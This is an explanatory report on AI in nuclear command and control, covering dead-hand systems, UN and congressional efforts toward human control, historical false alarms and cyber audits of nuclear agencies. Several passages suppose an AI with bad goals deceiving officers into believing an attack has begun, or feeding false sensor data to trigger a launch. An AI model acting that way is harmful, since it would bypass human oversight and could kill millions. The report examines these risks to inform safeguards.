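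The law's text doesn't mention AI or define "automatically". Either officers with standing orders or a computer connected to the missiles could carry out such a strike. Standing orders seem more likely because they need no new technology, but there is no public evidence either way. The law is probably meant to discourage the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war, so North Korea has a reason to make its response sound more certain than it is.

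The trigger is alarming even if people would carry out the strike. Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack endanger the command system. Conventional missiles aimed at a headquarters might be enough. Su and colleagues add that the law provides for pre-emptive nuclear use, even against a country without nuclear weapons. Under such rules, an AI might be able to cause a war without seizing any missiles, just by making North Korean officers believe that an attack on their commanders had begun. The law therefore increases the danger from deception as well as from delegation.

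### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a similar system for the United States in 2019. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shortening the warning of an attack, leaving the president less time to understand it and respond, and that an enemy might come to believe it could destroy Washington before anyone ordered retaliation. Their proposed AI system would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, using choices that leaders had made beforehand.

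Time pressure is a problem, though it is worse for some countries than for the United States. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the fighting of May 2025 Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. In their view, this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. No president or prime minister can hold a useful discussion in that time, but a machine working from the same data might not be able to tell whether the warhead was nuclear.

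Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, replied to the American proposal within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Schwartz and Horowitz cite, among other reasons for caution, the automated flight software that contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the trading programs that helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off share prices within minutes in 2010. They also worry that hackers could use an automatic launch system to start a war between their enemies.

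The risk of hacking may be the strongest objection to a dead hand. Today an intruder cannot hack the decision to launch, because a person makes it. A dead hand would leave that decision to software, and an AI that could feed false data to the system's sensors or change its rules could trigger a launch without forging an order or persuading a president.

Countries can also ensure retaliation in safer ways. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them doesn't need to fire within minutes. Their crews still need an order if the government has been destroyed. The United States relies on backup commanders, some of them in aircraft, to give that order. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if the government no longer exists, and the letter stays locked in a safe on board. The prime minister decides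 in advance, as in Lowther and McGiffin's plan, but officers have to conclude that the government is gone, open the letter and act on it.

British submarines also differ from American missiles in having no lock that needs a code from shore. Officers still check that an order is genuine, and several of them must act together to launch. An AI therefore couldn't cause a launch by stealing an unlocking code, but if it deceived the crew, there would be no coded lock to stop them.

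### Whether automation makes threats more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive reason to automate a launch. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. An automated threat might be more convincing, because fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching. A government could therefore use automation to protect a conquest as well as to deter an attack.

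Researchers tested the idea on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In the version given to a random part of each group, a computer would launch the strike automatically if it detected an intervention. The rest read a version in which humans controlled the launch as usual. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down.

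The result for the politicians is hard to interpret because, on average, they did not find the automated threat any more believable, which was supposed to be the reason for giving in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the system's novelty made the politicians less sure of their estimates, and that this uncertainty frightened some of them. The sample was also small: if about half of the politicians read each version, the nine-point difference amounts to roughly five people.

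The survey also told people that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies, and it probably wouldn't show them the program because they might find a weakness in it. It could also bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, partly because they dislike giving up personal control. They think a country would be more tempted if it were losing a conventional war or feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Their findings are evidence that such a country might gain something by claiming to have a dead hand, even if it had never built one.

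### The United Nations and Congress

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other countries how they apply those policies, but only voluntarily and without harming national security.

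The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear weapons state voted against or abstained. The earlier committee vote had 44 abstentions, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports the result as 115 to 8.

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly objected that the resolution paid too little attention to the benefits of AI, and they repeated their own promise of human control. Russia's delegate called the text premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate also wanted talks on the subject to take place mainly among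 countries with nuclear weapons. Seven months later Russia made its own promise about "human involvement and judgment" without defining those words.

Several countries without nuclear weapons had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought that one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, who rejected it anyway. *First Committee Monitor*, published by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, pointed out that the wording doesn't necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command.

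These votes suggest that the nuclear powers don't want other countries to define the promise or ask how they keep it, even through a resolution that set up no inspections and no new body. The votes are poor evidence that these governments want machines to launch their weapons, since several of them restated that they don't. At a meeting in early December 2026, the 75 members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers did not attend.

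Countries without nuclear weapons have also delayed a stronger pledge. The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 contained the broad wording about "all actions critical", but the published version left it out. Su and colleagues explain that officials from some non-nuclear states feared the wording would make it seem legitimate for *humans* to decide on nuclear war. Its removal therefore doesn't show that the United States had changed its position.

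Members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. The bill would have legally limited what the armed forces could do, but it didn't become law. Section 1638 did become law, but it is a statement of policy. In July 2026, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was still calling for new national legislation, arguing that a government can too easily change its policies.

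### Why human control is necessary but not enough

Kimball calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "clearly insufficient". A promise to keep people in charge does nothing to stop hackers, who aren't bound by it, and gives limited protection against deception. A president who orders retaliation because software has reported missiles that don't exist, or who yields to automation bias, is still fully in control of the decision. Su and colleagues quote critics who say that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

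That criticism goes too far when applied to the danger of delegation. Governments give Colossus, Skynet and WOPR their power, which a government that kept its promise would not do. As long as a person has to act before a launch, a software fault or an AI with bad goals cannot cause one on its own. The person may fail to prevent it, but *WarGames* would have ended differently if there had still been officers in the silos to refuse WOPR's order.

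To put this principle into practice, Kimball proposes that AI used for early warning have no physical connection to the systems used to authorize a launch. This separation would prevent a mistaken warning from causing a launch without human action, but a person could still believe the warning and act on it. He would also ban the use of AI to select targets for nuclear war plans and have nuclear states report regularly on their use of AI to a group of experts. The reports would at least show what each state means by human control.

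Nobody outside a government can currently verify that it keeps these promises. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show whether a launch requires an officer's approval. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret software, which the government could change after they left. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter hidden for years, which shows how little outsiders may know about such a system.

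Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, but they still recommend one because a government caught breaking a formal agreement would suffer more politically than one that broke a promise made only in a speech. They also want each country to write the ban into its own law. For now, a leader's wish to keep personal control may be a stronger protection than a promise of human control, though it is weakest in a government that trusts its machines more than its officers.

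## False alarms and equipment failures

Even when people control a nuclear launch, their decisions depend on what they see and believe. Accident reports and declassified memos describe several occasions when warning systems falsely reported attacks, and one when a base lost contact with its missiles. No attacker caused any of these failures. They are the best real evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes in time.

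### The moon over Greenland

In 1960 the United States opened the first of three radar stations for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The station, at Thule in Greenland, had been running for five days when its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon on 5 October and set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado.

The system should also have predicted where the missiles would land, but it made no predictions. NORAD's staff therefore treated the alarm as false, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower radar beam to the upper one. A missile could hardly have moved that slowly, because the radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning of a real one.

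Popular accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. In *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* (Today I Found Out), a NORAD officer calls off the alert after learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is in New York. Someone may have pointed out that Khrushchev was there, but *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues) also mentions only the missing impact points.

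Engineers made the computer ignore the moon. Vehicles near the antennas then caused false alarms, and later satellites and their debris did too. Each problem was easy to fix once it had happened, but the designers had not foreseen it.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The same attack appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon's war room and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the attack looked real because its pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

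Missile crews went on alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officials then checked the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts this check six minutes after the warning.

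According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. General Hartinger, the NORAD commander who later met the *WarGames* screenwriter, wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of money.

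President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once got a call from his assistant at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling the president when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski reportedly blamed exercise tapes, which fits 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit 1980 better, when a faulty chip filled the screens with twos.

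### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, according to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Bomber crews were sent to their aircraft anyway and started the engines. SAC's screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based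 ones that had supposedly already landed.

Officers soon had reason to disbelieve the numbers, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, as the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). But NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

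The alert still lasted more than half an hour. Podvig (2023) reconstructs it minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* but can't explain why the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference when everyone already thought the data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater say the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures, so a command aircraft in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had already rejected the warning.

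Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. A program they had installed to catch the error failed to detect it. SAC's crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its own conference. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its test messages. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, SAC also agreed to wait for a NORAD report of medium or high confidence, or for direct sensor data, before alerting its bombers.

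### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). Soviet relations with the United States were very tense. The computer analysing satellite data reported five missiles on their way from America.

Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust. Soviet designers knew about this problem and had placed the satellites to view rising missiles against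 black space.

Petrov's job was to report warnings. He had no power to launch missiles, although in the popular version of the story he saves the world by refusing to launch. The computer had already sent this warning up the chain of command, where at least three more levels, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it.

Specialists disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair thought that, with only a couple of minutes to decide, they would have retaliated. Others hold that Soviet forces at the time were organised to absorb an attack and then strike back, so a satellite alarm alone would at most have led the General Staff to send a preliminary command to ready the forces. On this account, the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching, and there would have been none. This fits what is known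 of Perimeter, whose sensors were also designed to detect explosions.

Petrov's alarm was therefore probably much further from causing a launch than the legend suggests. He still deserves credit, because he didn't know what his superiors would do. The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the data, so contradicting the computer took courage.

Russia had another scare on 25 January 1995, this time from a real rocket. Scientists had launched it from a Norwegian island to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile launched from an American submarine. It was flying away from Russia, but a nuclear explosion along its path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm.

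Russian satellites showed no launches from the missile fields in the United States. Forden and colleagues think this is why Russia's leaders concluded that the rocket was probably harmless. The satellites gave no such assurance about American submarines, which may be why the leaders tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. By 2000 most of the satellites had failed or were drifting out of position, so the same rocket would have been harder to dismiss.

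### Fifty missiles out of contact

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, five launch centres at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their Minuteman missiles, one-ninth of the land-based force. An officer who called for help said the crews had "no idea what's happening right now", according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

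The launch centres normally take turns checking each missile's status. One had started sending its queries out of turn, which jammed the line. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel. The crews took about 45 minutes to find the faulty launch centre and shut it down, and contact then returned. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) reports that investigators later found a circuit card an eighth of an inch short of being fully plugged in.

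Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the missiles could not have launched themselves during the outage (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010), although some headlines suggested that the Air Force had lost control of them. The details support the officials, because a jammed line can't supply an unlocking code or launch votes. The failure did weaken the Air Force's ability to launch the missiles when ordered, but an aircraft could still have sent the command.

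The more serious danger was that someone might mistake the silence for an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) notes that security systems at the silos, such as intruder alarms, go offline in this condition. The Air Force sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage (Pessin, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, 2010). The same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s, so technicians had a good idea where to look.

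### If one AI merged the data

In each case, people compared the alarm with something that the fault hadn't affected. If a single AI system took in every stream of data and gave commanders one verdict with a level of confidence, some of these comparisons would be weakened more than others.

| Case | What people checked | Would the check survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Whether the radar system predicted any impacts | Only if the display still shows what is missing |
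| Simulated attack, 1979 | Raw satellite data | Not if the simulation enters the AI and officers see only its verdict |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Sensor data, and the numbers on other command posts' screens | Partly: a fault before the merging would give every post the same wrong answer |
| Petrov, 1983 | Whether five missiles made sense as an attack, and then radar | Only if an officer may reject the verdict |
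| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Satellite views of American missile fields | Probably, if the satellites are working |
| F. E. Warren, 2010 | The silos themselves, by sending troops | Yes |

An AI might have dismissed several of these alarms faster than the officers did. For example, it could have noticed at once that nobody had reported an explosion after 220 missiles supposedly landed. It would be least reliable with something new, as the moon was in 1960, because its training data would contain nothing similar.

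Podvig points out that in 1980 officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could also see the sensor data. A sophisticated AI assessment would probably look more convincing, and a call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its answer. It would help if the AI showed its reasoning, as the software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 must do. But in 1979 even flawless reasoning could have led to the wrong conclusion, because the data described a simulated attack created for a test. Officers would still need to see data from at least two kinds of sensor without relying on the AI to relay it.

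### Working safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the computer's error and did nothing irreversible. They wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution that didn't commit anyone to an attack. The procedures had a further level, a conference that would include the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

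Scott Sagan, a professor at Stanford University, disputes this reassuring view in *The Limits of Safety*. He sees the false alarms as "normal accidents", which complicated systems will keep producing in ways their designers can't predict. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and avoided asking what was wrong with the design or their own organisations. A false alarm might have had a worse outcome if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

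The records partly support this argument. After the 1979 alarm, Hartinger promised "stringent safeguards" against a repeat, but less than three months later a different problem filled the screens with false missiles again. NORAD got the separate test computer it had asked for only after that. In 1981 the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed the system's shortcomings on poor management and inadequate computers. Four years later the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It also said that repairing the chip, the testing procedures and the facilities had cost more than $16 million.

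Sagan's coincidence is plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the United States convened a threat conference during a Soviet submarine exercise because one of four missiles seemed to be on an unusual course. If those launches had happened on the morning of 3 June, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens falsely showed 200. Officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning, though the screens would still have disagreed with one another.

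Hart and Goldwater are right that many steps remained between the false alarms and a launch, and that separate sensors worked as intended. Sagan is also right that this doesn't make the system safe, because the same checks could fail together. Individual judgement mattered most in Petrov's case, where he had to reject the computer's warning before any second sensor could have confirmed it.

### What a clean record can show

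Decades of false alarms without a nuclear war are some evidence that the system handles common faults, but they don't prove that it works in general. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents went to the next level, which is good evidence that officers can sort ordinary false readings from real ones.

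Serious false alarms are much rarer, so their record is much weaker evidence. This account includes six, in 1960, 1979, June 1980 (two), 1983 and 1995. If each had a one in ten chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all six would still be 53%. At one in a hundred, it would be 94%. It is therefore hard to tell a very dangerous system from a much safer one after only six alarms. It would take about 300 such alarms without a war to show with 95% confidence that the risk from each was below one in a hundred.

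Even that calculation assumes that every alarm carries the same risk, but the risk depends on how tense relations are, how many sensors are working and who is on duty. Forden and colleagues likewise argued that Russia's restraint in 1995 hardly guaranteed a similar outcome next time. Putting AI between the sensors and the officers would change the conditions again, so the old record would be an even weaker guide to the new system.

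## Security audits and break-ins at nuclear organisations

Attackers are harder to guard against than accidents such as the false alarms, because a person or an AI that fails to get in one way can try another. Evidence about attackers comes from official audits and tests, and from real break-ins at organisations that build or look after nuclear weapons.

There is no public evidence that an intruder has ever entered a system that could launch a nuclear missile. In most known break-ins, the intruders reached only office computers or a contractor. The table sorts the main cases by how far the intruders got.

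| Furthest point | Case | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Soldiers' online flashcards, 2021 | Details of weapons vaults and security routines in Europe |
| Public information | Russian procurement files, 2025 | Building plans for missile bases |
| Contractor | Westech, 2020 | Personal information and company documents |
| Contractor | Sol Oriens, 2021 | Payroll data, a list of contracts and part of a training memo |
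| Office network | US government personnel agency, 2014 | Background checks on 21 million people |
| Office network | US nuclear weapons agency, 2020 and 2025 | Nothing classified, as far as is known |
| Classified military network | Infected flash drive, 2008 | Not public |
| Weapon design data | Thefts from the Pentagon and its contractors, reported in 2013 | Technical plans, not known to be nuclear |
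| Weapon controls | Pentagon tests, 2012 to 2017 | Testers took control of unnamed weapons under development |
| Launch system | Navy transmitter, 1990s, and Minuteman silos, after 2010 | Weaknesses only, with no known break-in |

### Two weaknesses close to the missiles

The most serious finding concerns a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to American missile submarines in the Atlantic. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described it in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat published in shortened form as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). Blair wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a hole in the transmitter's computer defences that could have let outside hackers take control of it. The Navy then required submarine crews to verify any unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it.

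A hacker who controlled the transmitter could have sent a forged order on a channel that the crews monitor, but the order would still have needed valid codes. The Navy's response suggests that it didn't want to rely on the codes alone, perhaps because an insider might supply them. Under the new rule, however, an enemy could delay a genuine order by destroying the second source.

The other weakness was discovered after the 2010 fault that cut a Wyoming base off from 50 missiles. President Obama ordered investigators to look for similar problems. According to Blair, they found that internet connections at the Minuteman silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. Such an attack would have stopped missiles from working when ordered, but could not have launched one. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with Captain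 Remkus's assurance that "nobody could hack in". The Air Force may have removed the connections since, but the investigation's conclusions were still classified nine years later.

Blair's evidence for both weaknesses is what officials told him. He was arguing for taking missiles off high alert, and these stories helped his case. But military documents supported him on the main point in the dispute over the zeros, so his account deserves more weight than an anonymous rumour.

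### What the auditors found

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) looked at how the American armed forces would cope with a determined hacker. The board advises the defence secretary, and its task force spent 18 months on the question. The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the bottom two mainly use known software flaws, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws, even in well-protected systems. It put only a few countries at the top level, including the United States, China and Russia.

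The Pentagon regularly checks that its nuclear forces are reliable, but the task force found that most of the systems had never had an end-to-end assessment against a top-tier attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. Nobody knew how well the nuclear systems would hold up, though the task force did not find them weak. In exercises elsewhere in the military, however, small teams of official hackers using tools from the internet often caused so much disruption that the organisers had to start again without them.

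An end-to-end test is difficult partly because so many organisations are involved. NC3 systems are spread across the military services, combatant commands and other parts of the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The task force's main nuclear recommendation was that Strategic Command should make sure nuclear forces and their communications would still be available during such an attack, which is the "always" half of the old rule. The task force also believed that nuclear deterrence would remain viable only because the few states capable of a top-tier attack had a lot to lose. An AI that gave a terrorist group the abilities of a major state would weaken that reassurance. But besides their hacking skill, those states can wait for years and get agents into a supply chain, which an AI can't easily do for a small group. AI seems more likely to raise weak attackers to the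 middle tiers by finding unknown flaws for them.

In a later report the board advised that new nuclear weapons should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests of weapons under development. Testers routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. In one test, the operators noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around it. Some managers told the GAO that their systems were secure even though nobody had tested them.

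These results don't show that anyone could take over a nuclear missile. The GAO left out the names of the weapons for security reasons, so the public can't tell whether any of them were nuclear. The Pentagon may also have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some managers complained that the testers had more information than a real enemy would.

In other ways, the tests understated the weapons' vulnerability. One team had only 41 hours with a system, and another wasn't allowed to attack through classified networks. The tests generally left out equipment with no internet connection, the kind that matters most for older nuclear systems. A real enemy could spend years on an attack, so the GAO thought the known flaws were probably a small share of the total. The testers were also all human, and they worked years before the 2026 test of an AI on classified systems.

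The GAO has separately examined cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that designs and maintains nuclear warheads. The GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked for six basic practices, such as deciding who is responsible for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. The NNSA had fully adopted four of the six for its ordinary computers, including those used to design weapons, but none for its factory equipment. It had no strategy for cyber risks to computer systems inside weapons or in contact with them. Three of its seven main contractors didn't think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' security.

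By September 2024 the NNSA had carried out all nine of the GAO's recommendations. This was progress, but it consisted mostly of writing a strategy, revising rules and making a case for more money, none of which tests whether a hacker could get in.

GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), contains the most direct official finding about hacking a warhead. NNSA officials said that current weapons generally contain little at-risk computing because they are old, but that weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The agency was still working out how to list its vulnerable systems, and its factories alone might have hundreds of thousands of them. Tampering with factory equipment might cause it to produce faulty parts, which would be more likely to leave a warhead unable to explode than to set one off.

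None of these audits examined the systems that carry a launch order. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit that should cover them. Its auditors are to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review starts from the accident or crime to be prevented, whereas an audit usually compares an agency's work with a set of rules. In a fail-safe review, independent experts examine a country's nuclear weapons and everything connected to them, ask how someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority, and recommend ways to make that less likely. Congress ordered a review of unauthorised and inadvertent use for this purpose in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

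Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of these reviews in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central to decisions. AI may make all of these assumptions false. Williams also wants the reviews to extend beyond launch decisions to intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, where AI is already coming into use. Finding reviewers could be hard because few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations.

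The argument about testing is the most persuasive. An engineer can check that a strong link in a warhead opens only for the right signal, but nobody can check how an AI would respond to every report it might read during a crisis. Governments would also need to review an AI system much more often than a mechanical lock, because each review would go out of date when the developer changed the model.

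These reviews have a practical advantage over international promises of human control. A government makes its own weapons safer by reviewing them, even if its rivals don't review theirs, so it doesn't need a treaty or foreign inspectors. But outsiders may never learn what the reviewers found or whether the government acted on it.

### Ransomware at two contractors

Criminals have twice hacked small American companies that work on nuclear weapons and published some of what they stole. Both groups used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them.

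In 2020, a group called Maze attacked Westech International, a New Mexico company with about 150 employees. Westech's military contracts included engineering support and maintenance for the Minuteman III, according to the security firm Bitdefender. Maze copied sensitive data before encrypting it, and began posting documents online to pressure the company. Westech confirmed that the attack affected some of its systems.

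The evidence suggests that the theft was less serious than the word "missile" implies. Binary Defense, another security firm, reported that the files on Maze's website included some personal information, and that the group did not claim to have engineering data about missiles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Hits US Nuclear Missile Sub-Contractor* notes that Maze had made headlines a month earlier by claiming an attack on an egg supplier in Minnesota. Given such varied victims, Maze was probably looking for anyone who might pay.

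Sol Oriens, a consulting firm in the same state, discovered a break-in in May 2021. The firm works for the NNSA and had advertised for an expert with more than 20 years' experience of weapons such as the W80-4, a warhead for cruise missiles. Its data appeared on a dark web blog run by REvil, then one of the best-known ransomware groups. Threatpost (2021) reports that outsiders saw a payroll form with a handful of employees' names and social security numbers, a ledger of contracts, and part of a memo about training. Sol Oriens said it had no sign that the thieves had taken classified or critical security information.

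ITPro's *REvil hacking group attacks US nuclear weapons contractor* reports that REvil said it would auction the data and threatened to pass documents to "military agencies" of its choice. Sellers usually show samples that will attract buyers, so the dull samples suggest that REvil had nothing much better, but they don't prove it. A gang that found warhead secrets might have kept them for a private sale or been afraid to advertise them.

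### The nuclear weapons agency itself

Suspected Russian hackers broke into NNSA systems in 2020 as part of a campaign against several federal agencies. Turton, Riley and Jacobs (2020) reported the hack, citing a source who said it had affected only unclassified systems.

In July 2025 hackers got in again, this time through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They used a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet. The Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the breach of the NNSA's network and said the attack began affecting the department on 18 July, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The agency was one of at least 100 victims.

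The attackers' identity is less certain. Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reports that Microsoft had seen three Chinese groups exploiting SharePoint flaws since 7 July and was still investigating other attackers. The headline's claim that Chinese hackers broke into the NNSA goes further than Microsoft's evidence, which linked those groups only to the wider campaign.

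Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the attack as saying that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. The quote dates from 23 July, five days after the attack reached the department. The Defense Science Board found that intruders had often been inside a network for a year or more before anyone noticed, so five days was too soon to be confident about what had been lost.

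The NNSA builds and maintains the warheads, but the armed forces hold the launch codes and operate the missiles. A thief with full access to the NNSA's design files might learn how a warhead works, which would be a grave loss, but couldn't send an order to a missile crew.

### What has turned up on the open web and the dark web

In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that American soldiers at European bases had been using public flashcard sites to memorise their security procedures. Some cards showed which aircraft shelters had vaults containing nuclear weapons. Others gave the positions of cameras, or the secret words guards would use to signal that they were being threatened. Bellingcat found the cards by searching for terms connected with nuclear weapons, and the cards disappeared after it contacted the military.

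Russia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2025 the Danish news outlet Danwatch and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on more than two million documents from Russian public procurement databases. They included building plans for nuclear missile bases that Russia was modernising, with details of their internal layout and security systems. Officials had published them while buying materials and hiring builders.

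An AI with access to all these sources would have learned more about guarding nuclear weapons from soldiers' revision flashcards than from the deep web or the dark web. Anyone could find the flashcards with a search engine, while the dark web blog offered a small company's payroll.

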